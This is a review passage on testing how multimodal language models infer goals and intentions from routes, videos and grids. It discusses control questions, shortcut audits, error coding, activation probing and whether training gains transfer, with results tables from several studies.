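Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, built control questions into their tests by asking about each picture in stages. They tested GPT-4V, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and three small open models. One set of pictures was the astronaut scenes that the LIRAS study also used. The questions became harder in this order:

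1. What colour is the background?
2. How many care packages are there?
3. Judging by the astronaut's path, how costly is each terrain to cross, and how rewarding is each package?

The models named the background colour of photographed block towers almost perfectly but did worse on the astronaut pictures, where the background isn't uniform. Most of them also struggled to count the packages, though GPT-4V did better.

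For the last stage, the researchers calculated a coefficient for how closely each model's ratings followed people's average ratings, where zero means that the model's ratings don't rise or fall with people's. The coefficients ranged from −0.24 to 0.16 for terrain costs and from −0.02 to 0.39 for rewards. Claude 3 had the highest, 0.39 for rewards (95% interval 0.11 to 0.66). Two of the small models gave the same rating every time on at least one of these questions.

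A second set of pictures showed two agents on a grid. The red agent had ten time steps to reach a star, and the blue agent pushed or pulled boxes to help or hinder the red one. GPT-4V and Claude 3 always got the background colour right but had trouble counting the boxes, although there were never more than three.

When Schulze Buschoff and colleagues asked models whether the blue agent was trying to help or hinder, the highest coefficient was 0.19, from Otter, a small model. Claude 3's was −0.25, so it leaned slightly towards the opposite of people's answers. The coefficient between individual people and the human average was 0.93. They also asked the models whether the red agent would have reached the star without the blue one, which is part of judging whether the blue agent made a difference. GPT-4V scored 0.15 and Claude 3 scored 0.17, compared with 0.83 for people.

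The researchers think poor basic vision explains part of these failures. That is plausible, since a model that can't count three boxes will probably have trouble following who pushed them. But the early questions didn't test whether the model saw the facts that the later ones depend on. GPT-4V could count the packages correctly and still not see which terrains the path crossed. A better control would be to ask it to list the terrains in order, or to say which package the astronaut picked up.

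The answer format may also have lowered the scores. In the psychology tasks, GPT-4V could produce only one token, a short unit of text, and Claude 3 was limited to three to six, so neither could write out its reasoning before giving a rating. The models also saw only still images. Changing even a single character in the prompt could change their answers.

These results are out of date, because both large models are several generations old and o3's judgments of terrain costs already tracked people's ratings closely in the LIRAS study. The staged design is still useful if each stage checks something the next one depends on.

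### Which object is it heading towards?

The most basic visual step in inferring a goal from movement is seeing where something is going. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) tests this as one of 23 separate abilities. A model gets six frames in which one object moves among several still ones, and answers a question such as "Towards which object is the cyan sphere moving?" The sphere has no goal, so the question requires no inference about a mind.

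Another question is about the shape of the object's path, such as a line, a circle or a square. Guessing would score 25% on both questions. The researchers made the scenes in two simulators, ManiSkill and ThreeDWorld, which produce different-looking pictures.

| Percent correct | Heading towards, ManiSkill | Heading towards, ThreeDWorld | Path shape, ManiSkill | Path shape, ThreeDWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
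| People | 100 | 98 | 76 | 100 |
| o3 | 89 | 100 | 48 | 70 |
| InternVL2.5 | 89 | 92 | 31 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 | 98 | 36 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 69 | 30 | 29 |

The human scores come from 50 questions per task, each decided by a majority vote of three people, so a typical individual might score somewhat lower.

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always named the right object in one simulator but only half the time in the other. A model that identifies objects well in one kind of picture may therefore misidentify them in another, so a control question should use the same picture as the main question, not a similar one from another test.

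InternVL2.5, an open model, was good at judging where the sphere was heading but close to chance on the shape of its path. Gao and colleagues suggest that models do better when a few frames are enough to answer. The last frame or two may show which object the sphere is approaching, while the shape of the path depends on every frame. The answer in the food-truck task depends on the whole route, so a model could pass a control question about the final direction and still miss most of the route.

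The researchers also used control questions as a filter in a separate test, where models predicted what would happen next when objects collided, slid or dropped. They asked the models whether each scene contained a moving object, and what colour and shape it was. They then kept only the scenes for which all the models had answered correctly, which removed about 30%. Prediction accuracy changed by between −1 and 4 percentage points for the four models they report. It should have risen sharply if misreading the scene had caused most of the wrong predictions.

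Gao and colleagues conclude that poor perception is not the only cause and that the models lack basic physical knowledge. The result supports this only partly, because the filter didn't check everything the prediction depends on. A model can detect that a red ball is moving but get its speed or angle wrong, and either error would spoil the prediction.

### Controls for questions about real videos

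The overall EscherVerse score is a poor measure of how well models infer intentions, because Gu and colleagues also asked about things like hidden objects, changes of viewpoint and objects that bend or break. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 27 models, scored 57.26% overall, compared with 90.62% for the average annotator. It scored higher, 69.53%, in the Action & Intent category, where GPT-5 scored 64.66%.

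Gu and colleagues don't report human scores by category, so the gap on intention is unknown. If people did as well on intention questions as they did overall, the gap would be about 21 points instead of 33. A small comparison of questions about the same videos included 17 pairs with one question on physical dynamics and one on intention. None of three models did clearly better on either kind, but with so few pairs, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

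Gu and colleagues then paired 200 of the benchmark's questions with controls. Each control was about something the model had to see to answer the original question: whether an object was there, what someone was doing, or how two things were related. The model got the same 16 frames for both questions.

Six of the seven models got between 70.5% and 86.0% of the controls right, 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points more than on the original questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, got 40.5% of the controls and 38.0% of the original questions right. Gu and colleagues conclude that the smallest model is still limited by what it can see, while the stronger ones often recognise a part of the scene needed for the answer but still get the question wrong.

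Failures that a control doesn't explain aren't necessarily failures of inference, because each control covers one visual fact and a question may depend on several. Suppose a question depends on three facts, and a model identifies each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will identify all three correctly only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This model would do well on any single control but still lack a fact it needed on about half of such questions, even if its reasoning were perfect.

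Guessing makes the problem worse. A model that sees each fact 60% of the time and guesses otherwise will score 80% on a yes-or-no control, but it will see all three facts only 22% of the time. A designer can reduce this problem by writing a control for every fact the answer depends on, giving each control several answer options, and separately analyzing the items on which the model passes every control.

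A passed control leaves other possibilities open too:

- The model may notice a fact only when someone asks about it, as several did with the director's view in the Director Task.
- The main question may depend on something that happened between frames, while the controls were about things visible in them.
- The model may have understood the scene but not the question, or may have known the answer and given it in the wrong form.

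The order of the questions also matters, because asking a control question first can change the performance it is meant to explain. To find out what a model does unprompted, it is better to ask the control question in a separate conversation. Asking it first in the same conversation is a second experiment, which tests whether directing the model's attention to the relevant fact is enough to correct its answer.

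### Handing over a correct description

Even a long list of controls can miss something. A correct symbolic description avoids this by giving the model all the relevant facts. For a grid, it might list the walls, the possible goals and the agent's position at each step.

Suppose a model gets 40% of the goals right from pictures and 70% when it also has the description. If the description contains no extra help, the 30-point gain estimates how much misreading the pictures had lowered the score. Misreading the pictures then probably doesn't explain the remaining errors, although the model may have misread the description.

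Shi and colleagues did something close to this when they gave GPT-4o the correct actions from their household videos. Its score rose by less than three points, so misidentifying actions explained little of its failure. The LIRAS ablation also suggests a failure of inference, because Gemini's belief ratings remained almost unrelated to people's even though it had the same descriptions that the planning engine used successfully.

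A small gain from replacing the picture with a description is harder to interpret if the description is difficult to read. GPT-4o did worse with a maze written in a planning language than with a picture of it, but this doesn't show that its vision was perfect. A designer can check whether the model understands the description by asking simple questions about it, such as whether a wall separates two cells. If the model can't answer these, its errors on the main task may still come from misreading rather than faulty inference.

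A large gain can also mislead if the description includes extra help, such as the notes on what the food-truck student sees. A designer should leave such help out or test its effect separately.

This procedure suits grids better than real videos. The program that generates a grid can also output a complete description of it. No one can write down everything in a film of a kitchen, so whoever describes it has to choose what to include, and that requires judging what matters to the person's goal.

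### Sorting the wrong answers

Error coding works with any kind of picture because it starts from the model's answers. Gu and colleagues took 100 errors from each of three models, spread across the six categories in proportion. Two people who didn't know which model had made each error gave it one of eight labels, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the shares after adjusting for how they drew the sample. (No error fell under the eighth label, "other".)

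| Kind of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Placing objects or events in space and time | 28.8% |
| Taking the wrong viewpoint or frame of reference | 23.7% |
| Predicting physical outcomes | 14.2% |
| Recognising what is in the picture | 12.1% |
| Ambiguous question | 9.6% |
| Connecting an action with its goal | 7.4% |
| Answer in the wrong form | 4.1% |

The two raters gave the same label to 79.3% of the errors. This is good agreement for a task with eight options, since labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have matched about 19% of the time. But agreement on a label doesn't show what caused the error. Gu and colleagues say that the labels describe patterns in the responses, not the models' internal workings.

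The share of failures due to seeing depends on which errors are counted. It is 12% if only recognition errors count, and 41% if misplacing things in space and time counts too. Viewpoint errors are even harder to classify. In one example, models were asked which way a surfer was facing and said toward the water instead of the shore. They may have misjudged the surfer's position in the picture, or seen it correctly and reasoned badly about the direction.

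Few errors involved connecting an action with its goal, but most of the sampled errors came from questions that weren't about intentions. To learn why models misjudge intentions, someone would have to classify a sample of errors from the Action & Intent questions alone. About one error in seven was due to an ambiguous question or the form of the answer, and these errors are weak evidence about either seeing or inference.

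On a grid, a program can do some of the sorting by changing one fact at a time, such as removing a wall or hiding a truck from the student, and calculating what the correct answer would then be. If a model's wrong answers often match the answer for a particular change, that misreading is a likely cause. The wrong answer M > {X, Y, Z, N} has two possible explanations, which can be told apart over many items. If the mistake is much more common when a truck came into view only diagonally, the model is probably misjudging what the student saw. If it is equally common on all Last routes, the model probably doesn't consider that the student may have wanted the absent truck.

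Gu and colleagues trained copies of a small model on equally large sets of examples. Examples about intention raised its score on intention questions by 7.3 points, and examples about physical dynamics alone raised it by 4.3. Learning to follow movement therefore seems to help with inferring intentions, as we would expect if some of the original errors came from losing track of what happened. But the team ran each kind of training only twice, and the two runs on intention examples differed noticeably, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

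### Why an old diagnosis may not fit a new model

Models' ability to handle unfamiliar grids changed very quickly in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the aim of the game and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March.

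By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard test setup and 99.9% with one adapted to the model, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026), also with an adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

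Besides failures of seeing and inference, a model can fail because the setup limits what it retains. With the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of such changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings, although its visual ability and knowledge were unchanged.

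A route test could have the same problem if it shows the frames over several turns and the model loses its earlier conclusions. Someone who saw only the low score might blame the model's vision or its theory of mind. Running a few items with the earlier reasoning kept, and again with it discarded, would reveal the mistake.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the aim of a game, not whether it can infer another agent's goal. GPT-6.2 Astra's score therefore doesn't guarantee that it would rank the food trucks correctly, but the score is a strong reason not to assume that current models fail on grids just because GPT-4V did. Even the EscherVerse paper, published in 2026, mostly describes older systems. The best models it tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Gu and colleagues used the newer GPT-6 Sol to sort their questions by type, but they don't report how well it answered them.

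A retest should repeat the controls as well as the main questions, because a new model may fail for a different reason.

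## Right answers that need no inference about intentions

A model can name the right goal without inferring what anyone wants when some visible feature of the items correlates with the answer. Such a feature, called a shortcut, may be the shape of a route, the last symbol in a list, or a familiar scene that suggests an intention before anyone moves. The test items may also have been in the model's training data. Wang and colleagues put their items online in 2024, and the triangle clips that Zhang and colleagues used come from an open-access release.

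In the text version of the food-truck task, the notes on the last line are enough to identify the type of route, and the type determines the answer. A program could therefore get almost every item right without representing a student or a preference. Any test whose answers a program can work out contains a shortcut like this, so a high score means little until we know whether the solver had a chance to learn it.

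### A small model that learned the pattern

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn such a pattern from items without their social wording. They deleted the question and the description of the setting, and wrote the map as a string of 25 characters. They kept the student's positions and the notes on which trucks had come into view. They then fine-tuned T5, a small Google language model from 2020, on solved items. The table gives T5's Strict scores in percent.

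| Route types in training | Intermediate | Last | Previsited | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 92.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 96.6 |
| Intermediate and Previsited | 81.3 | 0 | 95.8 | 59.0 |
| Intermediate only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Previsited only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |

After training on every type of route, T5 scored twice as high as people who were given the text but no solved example (48%). But when a type was left out of its training, T5 got none of the routes of that type right.

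The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Each type has its own form of answer, and a model that has never been shown an answer with N left open is unlikely to produce one, especially when the items no longer include a question about preferences. People had instructions that explained the task. Wang and colleagues say that people, unlike T5, can do well without examples, but people given text had Strict scores of only 28% to 63% across the route types before they saw the example.

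In a test for the route-choice task, T5 was given one route at a time and classified it as Shortest, Avoidant, Reversed or Hybrid, with 94.9% accuracy. The descriptions of this test differ on whether T5 also received the map. A model that could recognise a Hybrid route by its shape, and had learned that Hybrid was the preferred answer, could choose it without using any information about the onlooker.

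In a harder version, T5 received the map and all four routes and had to label the routes in order. The maps fall into four groups, depending on whether the Hybrid route doubles back on itself and whether it passes near Y. After training on all four groups, T5 labelled 92% of maps correctly. The next table shows the results when the researchers withheld one group from training.

| Group of maps | Trained on all groups | Trained without this group |
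|---|---|---|
| I: doubles back, passes near Y | 98% | 94% |
| II: doubles back, stays away from Y | 100% | 66% |
| III: no doubling back, passes near Y | 92% | 52% |
| IV: no doubling back, stays away from Y | 79% | 36% |

A random guess at the order would be right on about 4% of maps, so T5 carried over a good deal from the other groups. It did much worse when the researchers withheld groups III and IV together, scoring 36% on group III and 5% on group IV.

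These experiments show that a model can learn to solve both tasks by pattern. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that language models rely on such shortcuts, but the experiments don't establish that GPT-4 did. If GPT-4 had used T5's pattern on the food trucks, it should have scored far above 21%. It did tend to copy the type of answer in the solved example, but that is a different superficial habit, and it lowered some of its scores. The evidence does support the paper's more careful conclusion that a high score after fine-tuning on its items would not establish social intelligence.

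### Shortcuts in other tests

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) searched eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts. They had a language model propose simple rules from sample items, such as always choosing the first person mentioned. They tested each rule on other items and counted it as a plausible shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether features such as an option's length predicted the correct answer.

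Four of the eight datasets had shortcuts. The worst was Hi-ToM, which asks nested questions about where one person thinks another thinks an object is. A model can score 95% overall by always giving the object's location at the moment the first person named in the question leaves. The same rule scores 99% on the most deeply nested questions, which are supposed to be the hardest.

Zhong and colleagues found that questions about intentions were less prone to shortcuts than questions that only require keeping track of events. The household tests by Jin and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues passed the audit. This is reassuring, but passing means only that the search found no shortcut, and the researchers estimate that language models find about 80% of simple ones.

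Training a model on a dataset that can be solved with shortcuts can make it worse on other tests. Fine-tuning a small model on one such dataset, ExploreToM, raised its score there from 49.5% to 96.4% but lowered its score on Hi-ToM, another theory-of-mind benchmark, from 38.5% to 32.5%. The gain on ExploreToM therefore doesn't show that the model got better at reasoning about other minds.

### When the scene gives the intention away

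*Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* appears to show that models identify intentions easily. It tested 37 models on two sets of questions. IntentBench has 100 questions about intentions, each with a single image. PerspectBench has 241 questions about perspective-taking, in which the model has to work out how a group of cans looks to a doll facing them.

Every model scored above chance (about 25%) on intentions, and GPT-4o scored almost as well as people, but no model scored above chance (about 29%) on perspective-taking. Larger models tended to do better on intentions but not on perspective-taking, and the two scores were almost unrelated across models (correlation 0.03).

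The human scores came from 22 college students. The researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of the students answered correctly, so these scores were bound to be high.

The researchers suggest that perspective-taking requires an internal model of the scene, which the systems lacked. Understanding an intention may require only learned associations between surroundings and actions. If so, the high scores are real, but the systems achieved them through a simpler process than simulating another mind.

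That is close to saying that the scenes reveal the intentions, as an open fridge does. People use such cues too, which is fine in daily life. But a single still image doesn't show a route, so a high score on IntentBench is hardly evidence that a model can infer a goal from movement. The researchers acknowledge that pictures like those in IntentBench may be more common in training data than pictures of a doll and cans.

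The models scored below chance on perspective-taking, which suggests that they consistently chose their own view of the cans. This is a good answer to a different objection, that the models couldn't see the cans. But we can't tell from these scores how the models answered the intention questions. A fairer comparison would use the same pictures for questions about intentions and perspectives.

Withholding the video is one way to measure how much a scene or question reveals about the answer. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) uses IntentQA, a set of questions about everyday videos with five answer options each. One question is about a child who points at something because the child wants a drink. A GPT model given the questions and options but no video scored 51.6%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, so about half of the questions need little or no video. People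 who watched the videos scored 78.5%.

Rahimi and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on IntentQA, and it scored 85.2% on the test questions, higher than people scored. They don't report its score without the video. Fine-tuning could have taught it which options tend to be correct, so the GPT model's 51.6% may be too low a baseline for it.

Their full system uses one model to propose possible intentions and another to choose among them. The 85.2% score comes from choosing among the test's options. When the system had to produce an answer without those options, its word overlap with the reference answers was 19.2 out of 100, compared with 19.8 for the 4-billion-parameter model before any training. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a correct answer in different words scores low, but the training brought no clear benefit here. The researchers say that answer options let a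 model exploit structural shortcuts.

### Looking inside the model

A model's answers alone may not reveal whether it has kept track of someone's mental state. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the internal activity of two small multimodal models. Its test, GridToM, pairs each of 1,296 short videos of a three-room grid with a text description.

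In one story, a white agent goes into the red room and a yellow agent goes into the green room. The white agent then moves to the purple room. If the yellow agent left its door open, it saw the move and believes the white agent is in the purple room. If it closed the door, it still believes the white agent is in the red room. The solver chooses between the purple room and the red room.

| Percent correct, video and text | Door open | Door closed | Both right |
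|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 100 | 6.2 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| The same, with altered activity | 63.8 | 51.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 |
| The same, with altered activity | 60.4 | 97.4 | 31.2 |

GPT-4o scored 100% with the door closed, but so would a solver that always named the first room. That solver would score zero with the door open, and GPT-4o came close to that. Li and colleagues suspect that models rely too much on patterns from well-known stories in which someone has a false belief. With the video alone, GPT-4o got 5.6% of pairs right, and in about nine pairs out of ten it named the same room whether the door was open or closed.

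In the smaller models, the researchers studied attention heads, components that control how much each part of the input affects later processing. They recorded each head's activity after the model had read a story and a statement such as "The white agent is now in the red room." For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether the statement matched what the yellow agent believed. The classifiers worked well for many heads in the middle and later layers, but not for heads in the earliest layers.

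They then shifted the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that the classifiers linked with correct statements. Accuracy rose, as the table shows, so the information they had decoded seems to affect the models' answers. Both models still scored far below people, and LLaVA-Next-Video got both stories right less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from independent guesses.

The figures for Qwen2-VL are also inconsistent with each other. A model that is right 60.4% of the time with the door open and 97.4% with it closed must be right on both in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the reported figure is 31.2%. Perhaps the researchers chose the strength of the shift separately for each column, in which case no single setting produced the whole improvement.

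We have not yet learned much about goals from this method. GridToM's questions cover where one agent thinks another is, but not why either agent went there. Even for beliefs, a classifier might partly be detecting whether the door was open, because the door determines the answer in these stories. To study goals, researchers could use routes with the same latest moves but different earlier ones, like those around Baker and colleagues' wall with a gap. There would be much better evidence that a model had used the whole route if researchers could decode the goal from its activity on such routes and change its answer by shifting that activity.

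### Do gains from training carry over?

Training can produce very high scores on goal inference. *MindZero* uses a ten-by-ten grid with eight coloured objects. A simulated person wants to put two of them side by side. The model sees part of the person's route and answers a two-option question, such as which object the person will pick up next.

The training uses no answer key. The model proposes goals and gives each a probability. It earns a higher reward when it gives more probability to goals that, according to a planner's estimates, explain the person's moves well. It also earns a bonus for keeping several possibilities open.

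| Grid questions, guessing gives 50% | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.2, no special training | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no special training | 83.7 |

The small model improved greatly, but its starting score was so far below 50% that it must have either consistently chosen wrong answers or failed to give valid ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.7%, so a general model could already do much of this task without special training.

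The training and test routes come from the same generator, and the simulated person always picks up the nearer of the two objects first. A model could learn these habits without learning anything that would help with a different person. The researchers don't report how well a simple rule would do, such as choosing the object that the latest move approaches.

They also trained models to help the person during the task. On the grid, a trained helper made the person up to 24.5% faster, while untrained helpers made almost no difference. But the trained model's instructions included the hint that the person goes to the nearer object first. The untrained models apparently did not get this hint, which may explain part of the trained model's advantage.

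The researchers trained separate models for household tasks, so they did not test whether skill on the grid carries over to a home. They say they used different apartments for training and testing, but one of the two test apartments is also in their list of training apartments.

Their best evidence of transfer is a small study in which twelve students did four tasks in a simulated home. A model trained only on simulated people helped the students finish 19.7% faster (standard error 6.3), while the same model without that training made them 2.6% faster (standard error 9.0). This suggests that the trained model had learned more than the quirks of the simulation, at least for chores like those in its training.

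Rahimi and colleagues tested their trained model on another set of videos, but with questions about objects and events, not intentions. The model's score hardly changed, which shows that the training did little damage to its general understanding of video. The test did not measure whether the model would recognise intentions in a new setting.

Zhong and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training models on Jin and colleagues' household questions, then moving the questions to five new settings, including a medieval castle and outer space. They trained the models in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the correct answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching them after writing out its reasoning.

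| Percent correct | Original apartments | Average of new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.3 | 67.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 83.3 | 80.9 |

Most of the gain remained when the setting changed, especially with reinforcement learning. Gains transferred less well between different tests. Reinforcement learning on stories from the OpenToM dataset raised the OpenToM score from 46% to 89%, but raised the score on another dataset, ToMATO, only from 67.5% to 70.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same stories lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8%.

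They also changed a few words in each story to change the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, accuracy fell by 17 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 8 after reinforcement learning. Both models had therefore learned to depend partly on the original wording, but the model trained with reinforcement learning, which reasoned before answering, depended on it less.

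*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) uses a similar approach, called concept hacking, with pictures. A model that passes the standard version but fails the altered one is probably relying on a shortcut. GPT-4o showed this pattern, and larger models were not reliably less prone to it.

### A checklist against shortcuts

A designer of a route test can check for most of these problems before drawing conclusions from a high score:

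- **Withhold some item types.** Train on Intermediate and Previsited routes, for example, and test on Last routes. Explain every permitted form of answer beforehand, including how to leave a truck unranked, so that a zero can't simply mean that the model had never seen the format. Report the score for each type separately.
- **Change the rule and keep the picture.** Tell the solver that the student always looks at every truck before choosing. A Previsited route then shows only that the student prefers Z to X, Y and M, and N could be anywhere in the ranking. A solver that has memorised the old pattern will still put N first. Count a pair as correct only if the solver gets both versions right, as in GridToM.
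- **Run a route-only baseline.** Give a model the moves without the map or the question, and see how often it can still produce the answer. Score some simple rules as well, such as choosing the goal that the latest move points to.
- **Run a scene-only baseline.** Remove the route and keep the picture, then remove the picture too and keep only the question and options. If the score stays well above chance, report how much the route adds.
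- **Use fresh items.** Generate them after the model's training has ended, and change the generator as well, because new items from the old one share its regularities. The grid could be larger, or there could be six trucks instead of five. When Zhang and colleagues added a fourth block to the Director Task, Gemini 3.0 Pro still chose correctly in all twelve scenes, so its success probably didn't depend on the three-block layout. People should answer the new items too, in case the changes have made the test harder for everyone.
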